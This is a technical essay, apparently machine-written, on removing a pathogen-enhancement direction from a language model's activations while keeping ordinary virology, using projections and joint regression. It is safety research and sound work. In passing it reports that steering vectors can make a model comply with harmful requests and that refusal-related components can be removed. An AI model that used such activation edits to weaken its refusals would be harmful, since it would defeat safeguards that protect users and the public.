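# Removing a hazardous capability direction from a language model while keeping the benign capability it shares

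## How hazardous and benign abilities come to share directions in a network

Unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities and keeps the rest. Much of the interest in it comes from worries about misuse. A model trained on the scientific literature can explain how viruses replicate and how vaccines work, but from many of the same papers it may also learn things that would help someone make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. A developer would like to remove the model's ability to help with pathogen enhancement without losing its ability to help with ordinary virology.

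In dual-use fields, it is hard to remove a hazardous ability without damaging benign ones. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) points out that benign and hazardous work in these fields share vocabulary, sentence structure and internal representations, so crudely removing one damages the other. The amount of damage depends on how the network represents the two abilities and in what sense they share those representations.

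### Activations and concept directions

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google, passes 2,560 numbers per token from one layer to the next. We can treat this list as a point in 2,560-dimensional space, where texts that the model handles similarly lie close together and certain directions correspond to properties of the text. An activation can have large components along many of these directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramid and peak, and perhaps one for the Matterhorn itself.

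A concept direction is the vector that a concept adds to the activation when it is present. For the virology pair, a simple model of an activation x is

x = m + R b + Z h + e

Here R is 1 if the text draws on ordinary virology and 0 otherwise, and Z is defined the same way for pathogen enhancement. The vectors b and h are the benign and hazardous directions, m is the average activation on texts with neither concept, and e is the rest of the activation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use the general form of this model in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, where an activation is a sum of many feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.

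The linear representation hypothesis holds that real networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its popularity to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which made this claim. The strong version, that all features are directions, is false because some language models represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, has plenty of support but is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can say that any counterexample is not one of those features. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and body of text.

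Whether a probe finds a direction can depend on how the feature is defined. Researchers studying a small network trained on the board game Othello fitted linear probes, which are classifiers that predict a label from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Probes for "black or white piece" reached 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece or yours" reached 99%. Someone who draws the line between virology and enhancement in the wrong place could likewise miss a direction that exists. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information when it writes an answer. To show that, researchers have to change the activation and see the output change. Another team did this by strengthening a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, which then wrote about the bridge.

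Lee and colleagues' catalogue of features does not include pathogen enhancement. They found linear structure for relations that are common in training text, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive. A specialised hazardous ability may be closer to the rarer kind, so we can't assume that h exists as a single direction without testing for it at the layer in question.

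### Projecting a direction out

To remove a vector v from an activation, first scale it to length one and call the result u. The number u·x, found by multiplying the entries of u and x in pairs and adding up, measures how far x reaches along u. Projection subtracts exactly that much:

Px = x − (u·x) u

The part of x at right angles to v stays as it was, and nothing along v remains.

A toy layer has two neurons, m is zero, and there is no noise. Let b = (1, 0) and h = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length one, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. A background text sits at (0, 0) and an ordinary virology text at (1, 0). A text on pathogen enhancement also draws on virology, so it sits at b + h = (1.6, 0.8).

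Projecting out h removes each text's component along h. The virology text has a component of 0.6, so it loses (0.36, 0.48) and ends at (0.64, −0.48). The enhancement text has a component of 1.6, so it loses (0.96, 1.28) and ends at the same point. The projection makes the two texts identical, as the developer wanted, but it also shrinks the virology text's distance from the background text from 1 to 0.8, so a fifth of the benign signal is lost.

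### Three kinds of sharing

The loss in that example came from the angle between the two directions. People who call two abilities entangled may mean this or either of two other things.

Nearly every text on pathogen enhancement also contains virology, so the two labels would occur together even if the network represented them completely separately. Suppose the hazardous direction is h = (0, 1), the virology direction is b = (1, 0), and separate neurons in the next layer handle each. Projecting out h then leaves virology intact, but a strong virology signal still makes the hazardous label more likely. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example from grammar, in which one axis encodes which verb a word belongs to and a perpendicular axis encodes singular or plural. In the paper's imagined language, the only verb forms in use are "goes" (70%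 of the time) and "walk" (30%), so the verb reveals the number. After the number axis is erased, the verb axis still carries 0.88 bits of information about number, which is all the uncertainty there was. Removing that information would require erasing the verb as well.

Two directions can overlap even when their labels are independent, as they would be in a contrived but possible corpus where all four combinations of the labels are equally common. If b and h are still (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), projecting out h still shortens b, the virology direction, by a fifth. The next layer can nevertheless process the two separately. A neuron with weights (0, 1) responds to h and ignores b, and a neuron with weights (0.8, −0.6) responds to b and ignores h.

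Directions in a network can overlap for at least two reasons. One is crowding. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more than d features must represent some with overlapping directions, which is called superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists superposition as a hypothesis. Crowding alone need not cause much overlap between any given pair, since two random directions in 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The other reason is similarity in meaning. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) draws on a long literature in which related concepts have substantially aligned directions. Virology and pathogen enhancement are very closely related, so their directions should overlap much more than random ones. A measured angle close to 90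 degrees would be weak evidence that the network has learned to separate them, because random directions are also nearly perpendicular.

**Computations that use the same parts.** With the same balanced corpus, the two directions can be rotated so that b = (0.71, 0.71) and h = (0.71, −0.71). They are at right angles, so projecting out h leaves b untouched. But both neurons now respond to both concepts, so deleting either neuron, or retraining the weights attached to it, changes both abilities. Shi and colleagues warn against the common mistake of treating a neuron that responds to several features as proof that the features' directions overlap, since a simple rotation produces the same effect. Similarly, an edit that adds a matrix ΔW to a layer's weights to disturb the response to h also adds ΔW b to the response to virology, unless the edit is designed so that ΔW b = 0.

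Dual-use fields probably have all three kinds. Ronchetti describes common technical vocabulary, similar representations in the early and middle layers, and neurons and attention heads that serve several concepts. The paper presents this mostly as background, and states that the closeness of its paired benign and hazardous queries was described qualitatively, not measured. The proportions matter because the remedies differ. Better-balanced texts or a regression can deal with labels that occur together, but neither changes the angle between b and h. A clean projection of activations does not by itself show how to edit the weights.

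### Forget sets, retain sets and two tests

Unlearning methods usually start from two collections of text. The forget set holds the material whose content the model should lose, and the retain set holds material on which it should stay as good as before. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, combine them in a single training objective:

L = L_forget + α L_retain

The forget term pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards what they would be if the model had only a novice's knowledge. The retain term penalises any change in activations on the retain set, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The biology forget set came from the research papers behind the benchmark's questions. The researchers also gathered benign biology text for the retain set, but used general encyclopaedia text instead because their method worked better when the two sets had little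 in common.

The benchmark in that paper, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has become a standard measure of hazardous knowledge. It consists of expert-written, four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. One version of the paper lists 4,157 questions, but later work uses fewer. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) gives about 1,270 in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, because a public list of the dangerous knowledge itself would be a hazard. Li and colleagues class general biology as knowledge to preserve, while the questions test expert-level virology, including methods for reconstructing viruses. The benchmark's designers thus chose where within virology the hazardous concept begins. Their one check on the proxy used 122 biology questions that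 they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

To test whether benign abilities survive, researchers mostly use Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a general-knowledge test. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) assembled its 15,908 questions on 57 subjects from freely available exam and textbook material. Like WMDP's questions, these have four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average on either test. On 1,270 questions, chance typically shifts that score by about 1.2 percentage points either way. A fully successful removal should lower the WMDP score to about 25% and leave the MMLU score unchanged.

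The benchmarks for hazardous biology and ordinary virology both have faults that matter here. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so a model can beat chance without knowing any biology. The study dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. MMLU's virology subject is a poor measure of ordinary virology, though it is the obvious choice. *Deep Ignorance* left it out of the measure of benign biology because the virology questions overlap in topic with WMDP's. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions it checked, against an estimated 6.5% for MMLU as a whole.

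A model can lose benign knowledge close to the hazardous topic with little change in its overall MMLU score. When Li and colleagues applied their method to the open model Zephyr-7B, accuracy on WMDP biology fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to chance, while MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Within MMLU, accuracy on college biology held up, but accuracy on virology dropped sharply. A 40-point drop in one of MMLU's 57 subjects lowers the average across subjects by only 0.7 points.

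### Which vector to remove

The choice of which vector to remove affects what happens to the benign ability, as the two-neuron example with b = (1, 0) and h = (0.6, 0.8) shows. A developer who has labelled only the hazard might subtract the average activation on background texts from the average on enhancement texts. The result is b + h = (1.6, 0.8), which includes the virology direction b because the two sets of texts differ in virology as well as in enhancement. Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias. Two other candidates for removal are h itself and the part of h at right angles to b.

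In the table, the virology signal is the distance between the background text and the ordinary virology text, and the hazard signal is the distance between the ordinary virology text and the enhancement text. Both are 1.00 before removal.

| Vector projected out | Virology signal left | Hazard signal left |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancement average minus background average, (1.6, 0.8) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| The hazardous direction h, (0.6, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.00 |
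| The part of h at right angles to b, (0, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The naive choice in the top row does badly on both counts, and it could still pass a careless test. It moves the enhancement text exactly onto the background text, so a comparison of those two alone would suggest that the hazard had gone. The other two rows trade one loss against the other. With thousands of dimensions, noisy data and many benign concepts to protect, the work falls into these steps:

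1. Estimate the hazardous direction with the benign concepts held fixed.
2. Check whether the data allow anyone to separate the hazardous part at all.
3. Choose a projection, which may subtract at a slant instead of at right angles, and establish what it guarantees.
4. Look for hazardous information that remains in correlated directions.
5. Carry the removal over from activations to the model's weights.
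6. Where there is a chance to influence training, arrange for the hazardous part to be easier to remove.
7. Test whether the hazard is gone and the benign ability intact.

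## Estimating the hazardous direction with the benign concepts held fixed

The group-mean direction is a widely used estimate of a concept's direction. It is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) cites cases where such vectors capture more than the intended concept. For example, adding a "happiness" vector to a model's activations can make the model comply with harmful requests.

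In the earlier two-neuron example, the group-mean direction was b + h because every enhancement text drew on virology and no background text did. In real corpora, some comparison texts will cover ordinary virology, and some hazardous texts may not be labeled as virology, for instance if they deal only with laboratory technique. The difference in averages then contains only part of b. A short calculation gives the size of that part, and a regression on both the hazard and virology labels can remove it.

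### How much of the benign direction gets in

Take the model of an activation from before, x = m + R b + Z h + e, and suppose that e has the same average in hazardous texts as in the others. The average activation of the hazardous texts contains h once, and it contains b in proportion to the share of those texts that have the virology label. The average of the other texts contains no h, and b in proportion to their own share. Subtracting one average from the other gives

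d = h + δ b

where δ is the share of hazardous texts with the virology label minus the share of other texts with it. It is also the slope in a linear regression of R on Z, since for a yes-or-no predictor the slope is just the difference between the two group averages. The unwanted term δ b is the omitted-variable bias. It vanishes if virology is equally common in both groups, or if virology makes no difference to the activations at the layer in question.

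Economists use the same formula to break down pay gaps. In *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI*, Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues (2024) analyse the hourly wages of 5,150 American workers who had never married. On average, the women earned about 3.8% less than the men. After controlling for education, experience, region, occupation and industry, the gap was about 7%. The women had characteristics, such as more education, that predicted wages about 3.1% higher, so leaving these out had hidden nearly half of the gap. The bias can therefore shrink an estimated effect as well as inflate it. In a network where δ is positive, the group-mean direction would be shorter than h if, for example, b pointed in exactly the opposite direction to h and its length did not exceed that of h.

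This example shows how the bias affects a removal. A corpus contains 1,000 texts, half of them hazardous. The virology label applies to 90% of the hazardous texts and 10% of the others. Let h = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), with m = 0 and no noise.

| Number of texts | Hazardous label Z | Virology label R | Activation | Part of Z that R does not predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 0.1 |
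| 50 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 0.9 |
| 50 | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | −0.9 |
| 450 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | −0.1 |

Each label occurs in half of the texts, so each has a variance of 0.25. The two occur together in 45% of texts, compared with 25% if they were independent, so their covariance is 0.20 and their correlation is 0.20/0.25 = 0.8.

The hazardous texts average (1, 0.9) and the others average (0, 0.1). The group-mean direction is the difference, (1, 0.8), which matches the formula with δ = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Although h and b are at right angles, this estimate of h is tilted 39 degrees towards b.

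Projecting out (1, 0.8) damages virology and leaves much of the hazard. The vector's squared length is 1 + 0.64 = 1.64, so b loses 0.64/1.64, or 39%, of its squared length, and its length falls from 1 to 0.78. The hazardous direction h keeps 0.62 of its length, so the network can still distinguish an enhancement text from an ordinary virology text. The projection makes the two groups' averages equal, which is a property that erasers such as LEACE aim for.

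If h and b are at right angles and equally long, the projection removes δ²/(1 + δ²) of b's squared length. That share would be 14% if the virology label applied to 70% of hazardous texts and 30% of the others (δ = 0.4). The share also grows with the length of b. If b were three times as long as h, which seems plausible for a broad subject compared with a narrow specialism, then at δ = 0.8 the group-mean direction would be (1, 2.4). Projecting it out would remove 85% of b's squared length, so a developer would have removed mostly virology.

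### Partialling out the virology label

The remedy is to regress the activations on both labels at once. The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem describes how this affects the coefficient on Z. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, traces the theorem's name to econometric papers from 1933 and 1963 and notes that statisticians already knew equivalent results.

Regressing Z on R leaves a residual Z̃, the part of Z that R does not predict. According to the theorem, regressing x on Z̃ alone gives the same coefficient as the one on Z from regressing x on Z and R together.

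The proof takes only a few lines. Write the joint regression as

x = a + Z β + R γ + e

Least squares chooses a, β and γ so that the leftover e averages zero and is uncorrelated with both Z and R. Now multiply every term by Z̃ and average over all texts. Three terms drop out:

- The constant a contributes nothing, because Z̃ averages zero.
- The term with R contributes nothing, because the first regression left Z̃ uncorrelated with R.
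- The term with e contributes nothing, because Z̃ is a combination of Z, R and a constant, and e is uncorrelated with all of them.

In the term that survives, the average of Z̃Z equals the average of Z̃², since Z and Z̃ differ only by the part that R predicts, and Z̃ is uncorrelated with that part. Hence

β = average of (Z̃ x) / average of (Z̃²)

which is exactly the coefficient from regressing x on Z̃. The argument works for each entry of the activation separately. With 2,560 entries there are 2,560 regressions on the same labels, and their coefficients on Z, stacked into a vector, form the partial direction. The formula divides by the average of Z̃², so it fails if R predicts Z perfectly.

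In the example, R is a yes-or-no label, so the best prediction of Z is its average among texts with the same value of R. This average is 0.9 with the virology label and 0.1 without it. Subtracting these predictions from Z gives Z̃, the last column of the table. The average of Z̃² is 0.09. For the first entry of the activation, the average of Z̃x is (450 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.9)/1,000 = 0.09. For the second, it is (450 × 0.1 − 50 × 0.9)/1,000 = 0. Dividing both averages by 0.09 gives β = (1, 0), which is h. Projecting out this vector removes h and leaves b unchanged.

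The 100 texts whose labels disagree account for 90% of the average of Z̃², although they are only a tenth of the corpus. Texts in which the hazard and virology are both present or both absent do little to show which of the two changed the activations. A developer who can label only a few more texts should look for ones with only one of the two labels.

*Linear Model and Extensions* stresses that the label Z must be residualized, while residualizing x is optional. Suppose someone residualizes only x, subtracting from the activations whatever virology predicts and then comparing group means on the original label. In the example this gives (0.36, 0), which has the right direction but about a third of the right length. That is good enough for a projection, which uses only the direction, but the length would be misleading as a measure of how strongly the network represents the hazard.

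The textbook warns against taking literally the common description of β as the effect of Z "holding R constant", because the theorem is algebra and assumes nothing about where the data came from: "We cannot hold X1 constant using pure linear algebra." To read β as h, we must also assume the additive model, in which virology shifts the activations by the same b whether or not the text is hazardous. If the combination of hazard and virology has an effect of its own, the regression needs another label, equal to Z times R. Chernozhukov and colleagues extend their wage regression in the same way, with products of sex and the other characteristics.

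Sometimes an experimenter can actually hold the other factors constant. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) estimated the direction for "water background" in an image network by placing each of 64 birds on both land and water backgrounds and averaging the differences. Since the birds were the same in both groups, the group-mean direction needed no correction. Pairs of texts could do the same for language models, but it's harder to write two passages that contain the same virology and differ only in whether they help with enhancement.

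### Many concepts at once

A text on pathogen enhancement differs from a typical text in many ways besides its virology. For example, it is likely to be technical and formal, and to come from a research paper. Each concept the comparison leaves out adds a term to the bias, so that d = h + δ₁b₁ + δ₂b₂ + …. The regression therefore needs a label for each concept.

*ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026) gives a full procedure of this kind for images and their captions. The procedure carries over to texts with little change.

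The developer first lists the hazardous concept and every benign concept likely to occur with it. If two labels are near-synonyms, the regression cannot reliably divide the effect between them. Zhou and Gerych merged tags that name the same property, such as "fuzzy", "furry" and "hairy". They used a network to score how well each tag fit an image, then grouped tags whose scores rose and fell together across object classes. They also dropped tags that were almost never present. The choice of benign labels also determines what "hazardous" means. If the list includes "discusses how a virus spreads" as a benign concept, the regression will attribute to that label part of what the developer may have wanted to remove.

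Next, every text needs a yes-or-no label for every concept, because the regression treats any omitted concept as absent. When a model tagged Zhou and Gerych's images freely, it gave each training image 8.2 tags on average, but when it had to answer yes or no for all 256 concepts, the average rose to 22.5. Forget and retain sets are also incomplete in this way. They separate hazardous texts from the rest, but don't show which hazardous texts also teach ordinary virology, or what else each text contains.

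The developer then records the activation for each text at the chosen layer and runs the regression. Put the labels in a matrix Y, with a row for each text and a column for each concept, and the activations in a matrix X, with a row for each text. Subtract the average from every column. With n texts, the estimate is

B = (YᵀY/n + αI)⁻¹ (YᵀX/n)

where Yᵀ is Y with rows and columns swapped, I is the identity matrix and α is a small positive number, the ridge penalty. Each row of B is the estimated direction of one concept. With α at zero, the row for the hazardous concept is exactly what the theorem gives when one partials all the other labels out of Z.

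A ridge penalty keeps the estimates from swinging wildly when labels are rare or strongly correlated. But it also brings back omitted-variable bias. The effect is easy to compute for the corpus of 1,000 texts:

| Ridge penalty α | Estimated hazardous direction, scaled to start with 1 | Share of b's squared length lost on projecting it out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0% |
| 0.01 | (1, 0.08) | 0.6% |
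| 0.1 | (1, 0.42) | 15% |
| 1 | (1, 0.73) | 35% |
| Very large | (1, 0.80) | 39% |

As α grows, the estimate moves from the partial direction to the group-mean direction, because a large αI outweighs YᵀY, the only term in the formula that accounts for correlations among the labels. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models (2018)*, which covers similar regressions in brain imaging, also cautions that weight penalties can suppress the weights of features.

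Zhou and Gerych set the penalty α to 0.01, which does little harm when labels are common. But the penalty's effect depends on the label's variance, and a label that applies to 1% of texts has a variance of only 0.0099. For such a label, a penalty of 0.01 would roughly halve the estimate even if the labels were uncorrelated, and would also change its direction if they were correlated. Hazardous texts are rare in most corpora, so a developer should add more of them before running the regression, or use a smaller penalty. A sensible rule is to use the smallest α at which two halves of the corpus give nearly the same hazardous direction.

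The regression also needs many more texts than concepts. Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend ordinary least squares for partialling out only when the number of controls is small relative to the sample. Zhou and Gerych used 256 concepts and 18,211 images, a ratio of 1.4%. The number of entries in an activation doesn't affect this requirement, because each entry has its own regression.

Finally, the developer divides the hazardous row of B by its length to get a unit vector for the projection. The original length is worth keeping because a very short row suggests that the labels account for little at that layer.

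### Why a probe gives a different vector

Researchers also often take a concept's direction from the weights of a linear probe. A probe can cover several concepts at once. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025), for example, trains a single non-linear classifier on all its concept labels together and uses the classifier's gradients to steer a model. But a probe predicts labels from activations, the reverse of a joint regression, so it gives a different direction even when it is trained on all the labels together.

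In the earlier example, the overlapping directions are b = (1, 0) and h = (0.6, 0.8). If the two labels are independent in the corpus, regressing the activations on the labels gives h, the change that goes with the hazard. The best probe has weights (0, 1.25). It ignores the first neuron, where virology would interfere, so it scores an enhancement text at exactly 1 and an ordinary virology text at 0. These weights are ideal for detecting the hazard but are a poor direction to project out, because doing so leaves 60% of the hazard signal in place, as the table of candidate vectors in the previous section showed.

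A probe can also rely on the benign concept. If we add noise with a variance of 0.25 to each neuron in the corpus of 1,000 texts, with h and b at right angles, the least-squares probe has weights in the ratio (1, 0.59). When activations are noisy, signs of virology are useful evidence that a text is hazardous, so the probe uses them. The same two concepts can therefore give a probe that avoids b or one that relies on it, depending on the noise and on how the labels occur together.

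The weights of a least-squares probe on a single label are proportional to the group-mean direction multiplied by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. The inverse reduces the weight on directions where activations vary a lot for any reason. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) call the probe weights the "filter" and the coefficients from regressing activations on the label the "pattern". They inserted artificial concepts, such as a printed timestamp, into medical and synthetic images, then measured the true direction by comparing each image with and without the concept. At all 13 convolutional layers of an image network, the pattern was closer to the true direction, but the filter was better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

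Neuroscientists had run into the same problem when reading brain scans. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging (2015)* points out that a feature with a large decoding weight may not pick up the signal, and that a feature that does pick it up may have a small weight. Regressions that predict the brain's response from the stimulus avoid this problem if the experimenter controls the stimulus. A developer who feeds texts to a network controls the stimulus in the sense that the text causes the activation. But the texts come from a corpus in which hazard and virology are already correlated, and reversing the regression does not remove that correlation.

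For a yes-or-no label, Pahde and colleagues' pattern is the difference of group means, which has the full omitted-variable bias. Because of this bias, Fel and colleagues recommend differences of means over probes only when other factors are controlled. Recovering h from a corpus with correlated labels requires regressing the activations on all the labels together.

### Group means against joint regression in ConceptBasis

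Zhou and Gerych compared group means with joint regression. They used SigLIP 2, a network that turns images and captions into vectors so that a matching image and caption are close together. They trained two small adapters on top of the frozen network, one for images and one for captions, which reduced its vectors from 1,536 numbers to 256. The images came from THINGS, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, and the test objects came from classes absent from training. A multimodal language model proposed 256 concepts, such as colours, materials and kinds of object, and labelled every image for each one.

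Overlap here is the root mean square of the cosines between all pairs of concept directions, so 0 would mean that all the directions are at right angles. With adapters trained only to match images with captions, the overlap was .171 for directions estimated from group means and .111 for directions estimated by joint ridge regression on the same vectors. The network was the same in both cases, so about a third of the apparent overlap came from using group means to estimate the directions.

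Reducing the remaining overlap required changing the vectors themselves, so Zhou and Gerych added a training penalty on overlap among the jointly estimated directions. The overlap fell to .057, close to the value of about .06 expected for random directions in 256 dimensions. Image-caption matching hardly suffered, with the correct match among the top five results 96.7% of the time, compared with 96.8% without the penalty.

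Lower overlap alone does not prove that the directions are more accurate, because noise in the estimates would also push overlap towards the random level, and nobody knows the true directions in this network. Zhou and Gerych ran a second, more informative test. They added up the directions of ten attributes of an image and checked whether the sum picked out that image from among 278. With the caption-matching adapters, the right image was in the top five about equally often using group means (57.2%) and joint regression (57.5%). The rate rose to 72.8% only after training with the overlap penalty. Joint regression therefore helped little with adding concepts together until training had also separated the concepts in the network.

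Group means detected concepts in new images better than ConceptBasis did. Averaged over 174 concepts, the probability that a random image with the concept scored higher than a random image without it was .907 for group means and .868 for ConceptBasis, although the comparison changed the adapters as well as the estimator. Zhou and Gerych give the likely reason, which is that correlated concepts mixed into a direction provide extra evidence. If most metal objects in the test images are also shiny, a "metal" direction that includes some "shiny" will score well. For the same reason, a developer who chose a hazardous direction by how well it detects hazardous texts would tend to choose one that includes some virology.

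ConceptBasis also shows that orthogonalizing the wrong vectors can lower performance without separating the concepts much. In one condition, the penalty acted on group-mean directions and reduced their overlap from .171 to .124. But when Zhou and Gerych estimated the same adapters' directions by joint regression, the overlap was .109, barely below the .111 without a penalty. The ten-attribute score had also dropped from 57.5% to 51.8%.

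The corpus of 1,000 texts suggests why. The true directions for the hazard and virology are at right angles, and the only error is in the group-mean estimates, which are (1, 0.8) for the hazard and, by symmetry, (0.8, 1) for virology. Subtracting from the hazard estimate its component along the virology estimate leaves a vector along (1, −0.8). This new direction is at right angles to the virology estimate, as intended, but it overlaps with b as much as the old one did, with the opposite sign. Projecting it out would still remove 39% of virology's squared length.

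Several methods for steering language models separate attributes geometrically. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs (2026)* describes a transformation of the activation space that makes the attribute directions orthogonal, so that steering along one does not move the model along another. *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models (2025)* removes from each attribute's activations their projections onto a shared subspace and onto the subspaces of earlier attributes. This resembles partialling out, but it doesn't use the correlations between labels, and the result depends on the order of the attributes. Both methods may steer well, but neither estimates how the activations change with one label when the others stay the same.

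### Evidence from language models

No published study seems to have regressed a language model's activations jointly on a full set of concept labels to find directions. The nearest explicit use of the theorem on a network's representations is in chemistry. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models (2026)* takes a molecule's representation and one of its properties, removes the part of each that the molecule's composition predicts, and then, as a probe does, predicts what remains of the property from what remains of the representation.

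The problem that joint regression would address occurs in language models and can be severe. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected harmful and harmless prompts in two styles, direct requests and requests framed as role-play or hypotheticals. In their training data, style and harmfulness went together 95% of the time. They then tested the resulting directions on prompts where this link was the same, absent or reversed. In the small open model Gemma-2B, the accuracy of the group-mean direction fell from 94.7% to 69.3% and then to 44.0%. The accuracy of a logistic-regression probe fell similarly, from 94.5% to 46.5%.

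The result was even clearer on a second task, where the concept was whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural and the correlated feature was whether the sentence had a simple structure or a relative clause. In each of the three models that Karlekar and colleagues tried, the group-mean direction scored 93.3%, 50.0% and 6.0%. A direction that detected only sentence structure would score 95%, 50% and 5%. The omitted-variable formula explains these scores. With δ = 0.9, the group-mean direction is h + 0.9b, which is almost entirely b if sentence structure shifts the activations much more than grammatical number does.

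Karlekar and colleagues' method, CARE, learns one direction shared by all contexts and an additional direction for each context, orthogonal to the shared one. On the harmful prompts, the shared direction scored 91.0%, 86.8% and 81.5% in the three tests. It lost a little accuracy where the old correlation held but gained a lot where it did not. Context labels evidently help separate a concept from others that occur with it. But CARE fits its directions by predicting the label from the activations, so they are still directions for detecting the concept. The comparison also did not include a joint regression of activations on both labels.

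The same experiments show that a direction can change a model's behaviour strongly and still be badly mixed. Karlekar and colleagues altered activations along each direction and measured how likely the model was to give the original type of reply relative to the opposite type. For harmful prompts in Gemma-2B, the group-mean direction lowered this ratio to 0.007 when the correlation held and 0.044 when it was reversed. A ratio below 1 means that the opposite reply has become more likely. Checking only that removing a direction suppresses hazardous answers therefore doesn't show how much else was removed with it.

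Hiramatsu and colleagues split mixed directions into components without using labels. They pair similar activations from two sets of texts, subtract one from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each difference as a sum of a few learned directions. In one experiment the two sets were biomedical questions and general instructions, much like a biology forget set and a general retain set. In another, they split a vector for "unsafe" answers and found components related to refusing requests, and removing these changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. The approach can find concepts that nobody thought to label. However, someone must then decide what each learned direction means, which they did using other language models, and the training doesn't ensure that a learned direction equals h.

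Extending joint regression from image embeddings to a language model's activations requires no new mathematics, because the theorem holds for any set of vectors and labels. Experiments have yet to show whether the additive model fits activations on dual-use biology well enough. An easy first trial could use Karlekar and colleagues' prompts, which are already labeled for both harmfulness and style.

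## Checking whether the hazardous part can be separated

A joint regression returns a hazardous direction whenever the labels are not exactly collinear, but that direction may not be the right one to remove. The developer first has to decide how much of the capability that accompanies the hazard should also be removed. The texts and labels then have to contain enough information to isolate the direction to remove, which the developer can check before editing the model.

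### Two possible targets

Removal can target everything in the activations that predicts the hazardous label (a broad target) or only the part of the hazard that the retained concepts do not explain (a narrow target). After the broad target is removed, no linear classifier can tell hazardous texts from others better than chance, a state called linear guardedness. The partial direction estimates the narrow target.

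The argument for the broad target is that a model may use whatever remains to infer what was erased. In the imagined language with two verb forms, erasing the number axis achieved nothing because the number could still be read from the verb. In the corpus of 1,000 texts, 90% of the texts with the virology label are hazardous, so a model that still registers virology can make a good guess at the hazard. The broad target also takes less work, since the developer needs only one label per text and no list of benign concepts. Anyone can test the result by training a new classifier on the edited activations. If a mistake could help someone start an epidemic, a developer may reasonably prefer losing some virology to trusting a list.

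The case for the narrow target is that a topic can predict a hazard without enabling anyone to cause it. A text about viral replication is more likely to be hazardous than a cookery text, but standard textbooks cover viral replication. How well virology predicts the hazard also depends on the corpus. If the developer added 4,000 ordinary virology texts to the 1,000, virology would be equally common among hazardous and other texts and would no longer predict the hazard. The broad target would then shrink to h, even though the network had not changed.

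The narrow target has some experimental support from image generation. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) edited the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4. An existing method, AdaVD, erases a person's likeness by subtracting the whole direction that the name contributes to the vectors linking prompt and picture. Upman and colleagues instead reduced the weight of the part of that direction shared with a few concepts they wanted to keep. Erasing Bruce Lee this way lowered the score for how well pictures matched his name from 30.77 to 18.42, compared with 20.67 for AdaVD. Pictures of Tom Cruise also changed less than with AdaVD, at a distance of 5.89 from the originals instead of 13.11. When Snoopy and Mickey Mouse were erased together, the new method damaged other characters less than AdaVD did, but it erased Mickey less completely, with a match score of 22.55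 against 19.93.

Removing only the narrow target makes little sense if virology supplies nearly everything the hazardous ability requires, because the model can still do most of the harm afterward. The list of retained concepts determines the narrow target, so it deserves as much scrutiny as the hazardous label.

### Which concepts to hold fixed

A concept that occurs with the hazard may be a prerequisite for it or a consequence of it. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (Adlakha and Kuo, 2023), a primer for physics education researchers, explains why a regression should control for common causes but not for consequences.

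Writing about enhancement requires knowledge of ordinary virology, which also shifts the activations in its own right. It plays the same kind of role as age in Adlakha and Kuo's example of shoe size and reading. Children with larger shoes read better because they are older, and the link disappears among children of the same age. An analysis that left out age would attribute age's effect on reading to shoe size.

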